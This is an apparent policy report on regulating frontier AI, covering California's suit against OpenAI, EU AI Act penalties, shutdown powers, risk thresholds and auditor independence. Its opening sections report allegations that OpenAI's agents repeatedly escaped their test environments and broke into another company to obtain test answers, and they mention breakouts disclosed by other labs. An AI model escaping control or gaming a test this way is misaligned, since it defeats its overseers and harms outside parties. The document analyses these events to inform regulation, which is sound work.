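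At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject as "incidents" involving the company and its models, so the inquiry had grown beyond Hugging Face. The subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball adds that, a day earlier, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was reported to be widening an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

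Bonta, the California Attorney General, was not satisfied with the answers. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

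The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. This is probably because the attack seemed to fall outside SB 53, as state officials had said in August. The older laws let Bonta make three kinds of allegation:

- OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.
- It broke its own internal policies.
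- It endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

The first two resemble breaches of SB 53, and Bonta can try to prove them by comparing OpenAI's statements and policies with its records. The third is a charge of inadequate safety, which SB 53 doesn't include. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as safety. The court will have to decide what was reasonable, and it has no technical threshold to apply.

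Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments. By itself, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because testers have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. The stronger allegation is that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out. If Bonta can show who saw those signs and what they did next, he won't need to prove how secure a test environment should be in general.

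Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that OpenAI said the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said it had cooperated with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. The allegations remain unproven.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer solely for refusing an information request or supplying misleading information, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Bonta lacks this power. The AI Office has asked developers whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If a developer answers yes and its own logs show otherwise, the Commission can pursue the false answer without proving that the model was too dangerous. By late November, though, the Commission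 had only asked the two companies for more information, judging by the steps Uuk describes.

### Flexible law or arbitrary law?

Bonta defends broad legal duties by arguing that they already work elsewhere. "Whether it's a car or a toy", he said, the law is "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Legislators can't list every way a model might cause harm, and a list written in 2024 would probably have left out hundreds of agents breaking into another company to find the answers to a test. A flexible word such as "adequate" can cover a new danger without an amendment. It also prevents a developer from passing the listed tests while ignoring an obvious problem.

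Car and toy makers can consult detailed standards and decades of court decisions to find out what "proper safeguards" means, but AI developers have very little of either. When a rule is vague, an official can decide after an accident that the precautions were inadequate, even if the same official might have approved them a week earlier. Vague rules also let officials choose which company to pursue for political reasons. New York's governor had a similar objection to her state's original bill.

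OpenAI complained of being singled out, and Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed breakouts. Because no enforcer can sue everyone at once, Bonta could reasonably start with the company that had the best-documented attack and, on his account, more than 80 losses of control. Without published criteria, however, outsiders can't tell whether the choice was arbitrary, because they don't know whether he would treat another company with the same record the same way.

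Vague duties are easier to justify when the authority explains them before punishing anyone. The AI Office could publish examples of precautions it considers inadequate, and give reasons whenever it closes a case without action. This would reduce its flexibility somewhat, but developers would know much more about what it expects.

### The available sanctions

The penalties differ enormously. For the three state laws, the figures come from DLA Piper.

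| Sanction | Who can use it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to correct a breach or reduce a risk | European Commission | In force |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | European Commission | In force |
| Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | In force |
| Penalty of up to $1 million, with no increase for repeat violations | California Attorney General, through a court | In force |
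| Penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeats | New York and Illinois Attorneys General, through a court | Enacted; both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Emergency shutdown order | California | Proposed |

State attorneys general can also ask for court orders under older laws, as Bonta has done. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to be ready to escalate from evaluations to market removal and fines. Removal works best for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because a recall can't reliably reach copies that people have already downloaded.

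For breaches of vague duties, the Commission should usually start with an order. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", which is easier to establish than an intentional or negligent breach. The order can name a specific measure, such as cutting test environments off from the internet by a certain date. A developer that ignores the order can be fined for that alone. The Commission then only has to prove that the developer didn't comply, and the developer can't plausibly claim that it had no notice.

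Starting with an order lets every developer commit one breach without a penalty. That is acceptable when the meaning of a duty is in real doubt, but it is bad policy for false statements and missing documents, because developers already know what the law requires.

### Would a fine deter anyone?

In a hypothetical case, a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could gain $50 million by releasing a model early and skipping a required test. It has a 10 percent chance of being caught, and if caught it would pay the maximum fine for one first violation.

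| | EU | One US state |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% × $20 billion = $600 million | $1 million |
| Expected fine | 10% × $600 million = $60 million | 10% × $1 million = $0.1 million |
| Gain from early release | $50 million | $50 million |
| Average result of breaking the rule | Loss of $10 million | Gain of $49.9 million |

The EU fine is just large enough to deter this developer. The $1 million state fine would not deter it, even if the company were certain to be caught, because it takes in that much every 26 minutes. Maximum penalties in all three states together would add only $0.3 million to the expected cost.

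However, the EU result would change if the Commission imposed half the maximum fine, because the expected fine would fall to $30 million and breaking the rule would be profitable. The same would happen if the Commission had only a 50 percent chance of proving a breach it had detected. Vague duties make breaches harder to prove, so they weaken deterrence even when the maximum fine is very large. A breach that is easy to prove may deserve a smaller fine than one that is hard to prove, but the law sets the same maximum for both.

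The €15 million figure matters more for smaller companies, because it exceeds 3 percent of turnover for any company with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it would be 15 percent.

Counting several violations could change the state result. At a 10 percent chance of being caught, California would need 500 violations at $1 million each for the expected penalty to match the $50 million gain. New York or Illinois would need about 168, if every violation after the first counted as a repeat. Whether those totals are realistic depends on how courts count violations. A false statement that stays online for six months could be one violation, or more than 180 if each day counts separately. Older laws can matter more than the new ones when there are many violations. Florida is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT under the state's consumer-protection law and other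 legal theories, and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). That is a hundredth of California's maximum under SB 53, but 50,000 violations would come to $500 million, and ChatGPT has far more than 50,000 users.

Repeated breaches also raise the chance of being caught. A developer that skips the test for five releases, with a 10 percent chance of being caught each time, has a 41 percent chance of being caught at least once. Investigators who catch it once will probably check the other four releases.

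The sum also leaves out private lawsuits. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not damages. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the companies to halt further development. A halt would cost the companies far more than any state fine. Even if the groups lose, as they may well, the companies would have to pay lawyers and might have to hand over embarrassing documents.

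Restricting sales could also hurt the developer more than a fine. If it earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, each month off the EU market would cost it more than $400 million in revenue. Damage to its reputation is harder to estimate. Banks and hospitals may avoid a supplier that a court has found careless, while ordinary users may not notice.

Other omitted factors make the fines a weaker deterrent. The gain from releasing first could be much more than $50 million if customers stay with the first product they try. The people who decide on a release may also care more about beating a competitor this quarter than about a possible fine in three years. The state penalties therefore probably work mainly as an official finding of wrongdoing. To deter a large developer through money alone, a state would have to tie the maximum fine to turnover, as the EU does.

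### Emergency shutdown

Fines come after the harm, so California is considering a power to shut down a model while it is still dangerous. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that would require developers to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A separate recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI to design more capable AI. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1, the bill introduced on 7 December, has a section on emergency shutdown. Bonta and the state's Department of Justice are co-sponsoring the bill.

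In an emergency, the state can't wait for the level of proof a court would require for a penalty. But mistakenly ordering a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion to shut down all its models would cost it about $55 million in revenue a day, and its customers might lose tools they depend on at work. A reasonable law would let officials act on strong preliminary evidence, limit the first order to a few days and give the developer a quick hearing before a judge.

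The trigger for an emergency order should be something officials can observe, such as a model that is attacking other people's computers or has left its test environment. If the law allowed a shutdown whenever a model posed an "unacceptable risk", officials and developers would have to argue about an undefined threshold with only hours to settle it. Officials should also be able to limit the order to a single model or test, since most emergencies won't require shutting down a product with millions of users.

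Even a well-written shutdown power might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. By Bonta's account, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI did not learn that it had lost control until days later. Nobody could have ordered the right company to stop during the attack. To act in time, the state would have needed a report of the warning signs in late May.

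## Setting and revising risk thresholds

Courts and regulators would have less to argue about if the law gave a risk threshold instead of a word such as "adequate". Setting one means deciding how much risk the public should accept and what test result would indicate that much risk. The first decision is political, because it involves weighing a model's benefits against harm to people who may never have used it. The second is a technical task for specialists.

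### Two decisions in one number

Suppose a committee of security specialists tells developers to hold back any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of attack tasks. Two years later, incident reports show that criminals attempt such attacks five times as often as the committee assumed. If harm is proportional to both the number of attempts and the success rate, the threshold should fall to 4 percent to keep the risk the same. But the committee never published how much harm it would accept, so it can't disprove a developer's claim that 20 percent was always the acceptable level.

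Leaving the political choice unstated also makes it harder to challenge. Voters can object to a decision to tolerate ten extra break-ins a year, but few will object to "20 percent on a benchmark", which looks like a scientific finding. Nobody would know whether the specialists were much more cautious than the public, or much less, as they might be.

Legislators can make the mistake of setting a measurable threshold without stating the level of risk it represents. One example is the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though it only determines which models get extra scrutiny. The Act doesn't say how likely a serious accident has to be before a model deserves that scrutiny, so it's hard to tell whether 10²⁶ would be too lenient.

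Deciding how much risk is acceptable can't be completely separate from deciding what test result to require. A limit of one disaster in a billion uses is pointless if testers can only detect one in a thousand, so politicians need to know what testers can measure before choosing a limit. They can still publish the acceptable risk and the test result as separate figures, along with the calculation that connects them.

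### How nuclear power and aviation got their numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear power plants in 1986. Under these goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' existing risks of death, a comparison that people outside the industry could understand. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the yearly limit for deaths soon after a nuclear accident was 5 in 10 million. The yearly risk of dying from cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the limit for cancer deaths was 2 in a million.

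Engineers then worked out what this meant for a reactor. The NRC came to use benchmarks of less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of operation and less than one large early release of radioactivity in 100,000 years. The NRC made both the political and the technical decision, but published them as separate figures. It did so after a two-year trial of a preliminary version. Its commissioners also had some political authority because the president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The goals guide the NRC's rules but are not conditions of a plant's licence.

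Aviation regulators require that any system failure that would cause a catastrophe, usually the loss of the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". They interpret this as less than once in a billion flight hours. European guidance explains the number. Large aircraft had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures:

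1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The guidance admits that the figure of 100 was arbitrary.

Nobody can test for a billion hours, which would take a single aircraft about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts. If a main system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup once in 10,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers know these rates because airlines and manufacturers keep records on thousands of identical parts. Nuclear engineers have similar records for pumps and valves, along with physical models of how a reactor overheats and data on the weather and population around each plant.

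Accidents then show whether the calculations were too optimistic. By 2011, five power reactors worldwide had melted down in roughly 14,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,800 reactor-years. That rate is much worse than the NRC's benchmark, though the NRC supervised only one of the five reactors.

AI developers lack most of this data. A model has no parts with known failure rates, and its safeguards may not be independent. If refusals and monitoring fail independently, each 1 percent of the time, both will fail in about one of every 10,000 attempts. But an attacker who finds wording that gets past both can succeed every time. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people attempt an attack with a model, and no model stays in use long enough to produce decades of records. AI testers do have the advantage of being able to run identical copies of a model thousands of times.

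The older fields also left the risks that most resemble those of AI out of their numerical thresholds. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Aviation regulators require a more rigorous development process for software whose errors would have worse consequences, but they don't ask for the probability of an error. A frontier model is software that some people will deliberately misuse, so a threshold like one in a billion is unrealistic for now. A first threshold will have to be much cruder, and process duties will have to cover the risks it misses.

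### Four procedures compared

| Who sets the threshold | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Resistance to capture by industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standards body | Slow, usually years | Weak on acceptable risk | Broad | Weak |
| Regulator, through its own rules | Moderate, often a year or more | Strong | Depends on its staff | Moderate |
| Standing expert committee, with expiry dates | Fast, possibly months | Moderate, if elected officials set the acceptable risk | Strong | Moderate |
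| Strictest practice among developers | Fast | Weak | Strong on what is feasible | Weak |

Consensus bodies are good at working out test methods that many companies can use. But Europe's first AI standard took 41 months, and large companies can afford to send more staff to committee meetings than consumer groups can. The public also sees little of the work until late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the main EU drafts were still confidential in early 2026. To save time, the standards organisations decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage, which leaves less opportunity to revise them.

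A regulator has a clearer right to impose a numerical threshold, because it answers to elected politicians and courts can review its rules. Under Article 41 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications", but only after it has requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused or failed to deliver a suitable one. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models, so it can't yet use this power for them.

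A standing committee could issue a provisional threshold within months and replace it as the evidence improves. The California Assembly's analysis of a bill on AI auditors describes a similar commission, which would publish minimum standards for compliance with existing law and advanced standards that reflect emerging best practice. The NRC's two-year trial is a precedent for giving such standards expiry dates, which the analysis doesn't mention.

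The main weakness of a committee is that the pool of experts is small and many of them have ties to developers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a claim by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, that Anthropic has "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". He said several safety groups had privately agreed with a statement criticising the company but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. This is one critic's account, but experts do take jobs at developers. Tino Cuéllar, who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie report about SB 53, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A committee could reduce the problem by paying its members, barring them from holding shares in developers and publishing dissenting opinions.

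The fourth procedure takes the strictest threshold that any developer already uses and applies it to every developer. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) supports something similar, a federal agency that could turn industry's best practices into binding standards. Adopting an existing threshold is politically easier than inventing one, since CSIS finds that the state rules that became law mostly mirror what industry already does. But a developer whose models are poor at hacking loses nothing by promising to hold back any model that is good at it, so the strictest promise may come from the company with the least at stake. Companies would also promise less if any promise could become law.

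US air pollution law deals with part of this problem. New factories that are major emitters of hazardous pollutants must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source. Within eight years, the Environmental Protection Agency has to examine whether the remaining risk is too high. Regulators can therefore start with what companies have shown to be feasible and decide later how much risk is acceptable, which is a harder question. The same order makes sense for AI, although eight years is much too long.

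A combination would probably work best. The legislature would state the acceptable risk, and a committee would propose how to measure it, starting from the strictest current practice. The regulator would then make that measure binding after a short public consultation.

### California's proposed baseline standards

California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November 2026, recommends that the state set baseline standards. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's summary, "all AI companies" would have to follow the standards, and independent testers would check models during training and development and after release. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, adds that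 the standards would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards. Using existing standards would save California work on test methods, but there is no agreed international risk threshold for it to adopt.

The proposal is a large change for the state. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have created a board to oversee frontier models. Stanford Law School describes SB 53 as what California's political process would accept after that veto: "transparency and incident reporting without substantive safety mandates". The new standards still need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on "robust standards" in January, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford think a law early in 2027 is very possible.

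The day after the report came out, the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collected reactions from supporters. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers, particularly liked that the report combined government minimum standards with independent verification. AVERI wanted the governor to call a special session instead of waiting for the regular legislative session. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, also praised the report but expected disputes over cost, timing and whether states or the federal government should have the power.

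Before the report appeared, Anthropic had suggested a different approach. It told Newsom that officials should be able to ask a court to block the release of a model that poses a "serious risk" to the public, according to *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026). This could stop a dangerous model even without a written threshold for that danger. But a judge would have to decide what "serious" means as the release date approached, with experts on both sides. The two approaches would work better together, because a baseline standard would give the judge a starting point.

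Much of the industry would prefer neither. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October as delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. They were reacting to federal policy, not to California's proposal, which came a month later. TechNet complained that the Illinois audit required subjective judgements without national standards. That complaint applies only partly here, because state standards would make the judgements less subjective, but companies might have to meet different standards in each state.

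One good objection to the design is also that a standard for every AI company could burden a small firm whose model can't do anything dangerous, unless the requirements increase with a model's abilities. Another is that a developer that used to do more than the minimum may decide that passing is enough. The distinction between minimum and advanced standards in the Assembly's analysis might help if large customers or insurers start asking for the advanced level.

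### Could an early threshold do more harm than good?

Once a law names a test, developers build teams around it, auditors learn to run it and contracts refer to it. Everyone involved then has a reason to resist a better test. Developers may also train their models to do well on the official test. A measure can quickly fall behind research. Nannini and colleagues report that researchers' classifications of attacks on AI agents came too late for the drafting of the EU's cybersecurity standard, so the January 2026 drafts did not reflect them.

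Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, argue more generally against "premature standardisation" while few metrics have an agreed passing score. A robustness result for a bank's chatbot may also mean little for a medical tool. Where no good benchmark exists, they would rather let assessors use structured expert judgement and have the assessors record how they reached it.

The usual answer to this objection is to give thresholds expiry dates and revise them after incidents. Expiry dates matter because regulators can easily leave a power to revise a threshold unused. The European Commission, for example, has left the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at its 2024 level. If the threshold had expired after a year, the Commission would have had to decide whether to keep it.

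Revising thresholds after an incident works best if the political decision about how much risk is acceptable is separate from the technical estimates of risk. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. US investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had relied on unrealistic assumptions about how pilots would respond to a fault. They recommended changes to how manufacturers make those assumptions, and did not need to reconsider how many crashes are acceptable.

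These remedies have limits. A committee can renew an expiring threshold every year without properly reviewing it. Developers may begin training under one threshold and finish under another. Incidents reveal only the dangers that have appeared, and waiting for a catastrophe before revising a catastrophic-risk threshold would defeat its purpose, so near misses have to trigger revisions too. California's proposals would help by widening incident reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

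Even so, the lock-in argument is a stronger reason for governments to make thresholds temporary than to wait to set them. Without an official threshold, a developer's choice can become industry custom, and legislators may later copy it into law.

### When the product keeps changing

EU product law generally assumes that a manufacturer finishes a product, shows that it meets the requirements and then sells it. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the product needs a new assessment. This works well for a lift or a pacemaker, but less well for an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of actions using other software), because the agent may behave differently as it accumulates memory and feedback.

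A recruitment agent might pass a bias test in January but, because it remembers which candidates recruiters preferred, reject far more women by June than it did in the test. Since nobody changed its code, it's hard to say when the modification happened. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The draft standard on risk management includes autonomy and adaptiveness among the factors developers should consider, but Nannini and colleagues cite a prediction by The Future Society, a think tank, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

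Frontier models have a similar problem, partly because developers update them often and customers connect them to new tools. A model that can only write text poses much less risk than the same model with an administrator's password. Agents therefore shift much of the risk from the model to the choices of whoever deploys it, as Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025).

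A threshold for such systems should apply to a described configuration, including the model version, its tools, its memory and its permissions. The developer would test again when any of these changed significantly. Because small changes can add up, the developer should compare each update with the last fully tested version, not with the previous update. If a rule instead required a new test whenever an update raised the success rate on attack tasks by more than 3 percentage points over the previous version, ten updates of 1 point each would raise it by 10 points without triggering a test.

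### Regulatory learning

"Regulatory learning" means using the evidence from each assessment to improve the rules. Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI Office, propose a cycle with five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. In the mapping stage, lawyers and engineers translate a legal duty into a test and record why they chose that test. They then run the test, report the results in a form that others can compare, and pass on what they learned. Authorities then analyse the reports together and change guidance, standards or the law.

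Under the proposal, assessors would record decisions that they now mostly make in private. Suppose 30 assessors each have to decide how many failed attacks are enough to call a safeguard strong. If they all write down their number and reasons, the authority can see whether they roughly agree. It can also check later whether the safeguards that passed under the more lenient numbers failed more often. That evidence would be a much better basis for a threshold than a committee's guess.

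Buscemi and colleagues concede that their cycle gives no instructions for its hardest step, translating a legal concept into a measurement. They also report on a review of a decade of financial "sandboxes", in which regulators supervise trials of new products. The review found limited evidence that the benefits to participating companies led to improvements in the wider regulatory system. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that authorities need to set their questions in advance, keep negative results and have a definite process for using findings to change the rules. EU countries must each have at least one AI sandbox by August 2027, a year later than originally planned, so they still have time to adopt these practices.

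### A provisional threshold for cyberattacks

This example uses only invented numbers to show how the parts of a threshold could fit together for a model that might break into company networks.

| Part | Provisional choice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | One extra serious break-in a year for each released model | Legislature |
| Measure | Share of runs in which the model takes control of a simulated, actively defended network, with its safeguards off and no human help | Expert committee |
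| Value | 5 percent | Expert committee, by calculation |
| Margin for error | The developer must show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent | Regulator |
| Consequence of failing | Only vetted customers may use the model's cyber abilities | Regulator |
| Review trigger | A real break-in by a model that passed, or an outside test that contradicts the developer's | Regulator |
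| Expiry | Six months | Regulator |

The 5 percent value is based on an estimate that someone will get past the model's safeguards and use the model to attack a well-defended network about 20 times a year. If 5 percent of these attempts succeed, the result is one break-in a year. The estimate of 20 is the weakest part of the calculation. If incident reports led the committee to raise it to 100, the committee would lower the value to 1 percent, and the legislature wouldn't need to reconsider how much risk it accepts.

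To meet the margin for error, a developer would need about 60 runs without a success, or about 95 with one. At 1 percent, it would need about 300 without a success. The committee should spread the runs across several networks, because 60 failures on one network might only mean that this network is unusually secure. The developer should also keep raising the model's token budget until its score stops improving. Building the defended networks would be the main cost.

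The leading models might fail this test immediately, because two of them already succeed every time if nobody is defending the network. Their developers would then call the threshold unreasonable. The legislature could respond by accepting more break-ins in return for wider access to the models, but it would have to do so openly.

Six months is a short time for a rule to last, but at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that models can complete would more than double in that time. If the threshold simply expired, developers would gain from delaying its replacement. It would be better to keep the old value as a minimum but stop letting developers cite it as evidence that their models are safe enough. Developers would then have a reason to want the new threshold on time.

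## Choosing who does the checking

Even when a threshold is well chosen, someone has to measure models against it. The checkers could be public officials, auditors hired by the developer, government-licensed private firms, or evaluators stationed inside the company. These designs differ in who appoints and pays the checkers, what they may examine, who answers for their mistakes, and how they tend to fail.

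### A public regulator with its own testers

The European Commission's AI Office is the main example. The Commission appoints its staff and pays them from the EU budget, so a developer can't pick a lenient official or threaten to go elsewhere. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. If the Office makes a mistake, the developer can go to the EU's courts, and the European Parliament can question the Commission.

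The Office is short of staff, though. Stan reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. If a moderately thorough examination took six people four months, the unit could complete 18 a year by doing nothing else. If a dozen developers each released a model every three months, there would be 48 models a year to examine. The Office could examine only a minority of them and would have to rely on the developers' own documents for the rest.

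The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dealt with a similar shortage by letting Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority. Flight-control software on the 737 MAX later contributed to two crashes. Boeing had given this software much more power over the aircraft during development, and a US House committee found in 2020 that key FAA officials hadn't known about the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure.

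Delegation had worked reasonably well for decades, because most parts of a new aircraft resemble parts of an old one. It failed on the MAX partly because the FAA didn't understand the one part that was new and dangerous. The AI Office could leave routine checks to outsiders, such as whether a developer encrypts its model's weights, but it needs enough experts of its own to recognise an unfamiliar danger. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 modelling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA, with qualified third parties testing powerful models and the government able to block a release. Regulators following that model would need the same in-house expertise.

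### Auditors whom the developer hires

In Illinois, each large developer will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor answers for its mistakes mainly to its client, which is unlikely to complain about a missed breach.

California has added a public register of auditors. Under AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must:

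- disclose the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about their accuracy
- keep their evidence for 10 years
- describe in each report any gaps in the access or information they had
- refuse to audit systems or controls that they helped to build

The third duty is especially useful, because it would let readers tell a thorough audit from one in which the developer withheld the model. The rules on changing jobs are weaker. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit. The enacted law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and accept a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

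Registration also doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. The law requires no exam, and the agency doesn't routinely receive audit reports. The agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation, and can remove the auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The register will probably have little effect on frontier developers at first, because California doesn't yet require them to have an audit. The state has, however, required independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

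Both states let the company choose its auditor. Suppose five audit firms catch 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40 percent of breaches. A developer that wants few breaches found will hire the fifth, while a lottery would give it an auditor that catches 68 percent on average. If developers choose, the stricter firms would also lose clients until they relaxed their standards or closed.

The best evidence that this happens comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial in the state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The trial included 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

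- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the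 new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had an advantage over AI auditing, because a second engineer could repeat a measurement in the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and paying them from a pool won't resolve that. But much of an audit of a developer's framework is closer to the Gujarat measurements. A second auditor can check whether the outside testers had 20 days, or rerun a sample of the tests.

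A pool would be affordable. If 10 large developers each paid $1 million a year for an audit and a second team repeated a fifth of the work at the same rate, the total would be $12 million a year. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, similarly suggests government money or "pooled funding" to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore such alternatives, along with standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

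### Licensed verification organizations

Governments could also license the private checkers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, sets out the theory. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk. Private regulators get a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes. Every developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government supervises the regulators and revokes the licence of any that fail.

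This would let a government use expertise it can't hire and update technical methods without passing new laws. But competition could also reward leniency, so the theory depends on the government noticing which private regulators get bad results. That is feasible for common harms, such as errors in medical advice, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a careful private regulator oversees 10 developers and keeps each one's yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, while a careless competitor oversees 10 developers with a risk of 1 in 100 each. After five years, the careful regulator has a 95 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has a 61 percent chance. A government would therefore have to judge the regulators by near misses and repeat tests, which would again require agreement on a test.

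The first version of California's SB 813 was close to this theory, but the last was some way from it. The versions are easy to confuse because they share a bill number.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would recognise the private bodies | What the assessed company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Civil immunity for harm from a certified model |
| Mid-2026 | A new state commission, which would also write minimum and advanced standards | An audit would be relevant evidence in court |
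| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence in court, but not conclusive |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the immunity that the bill's first version offered certified developers. That immunity would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but also to find the most lenient certifier, and victims would have borne the losses from a bad certificate. Legislators later weakened the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then dropped the presumption too.

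The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. It reports each year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. Developers don't have to use an IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

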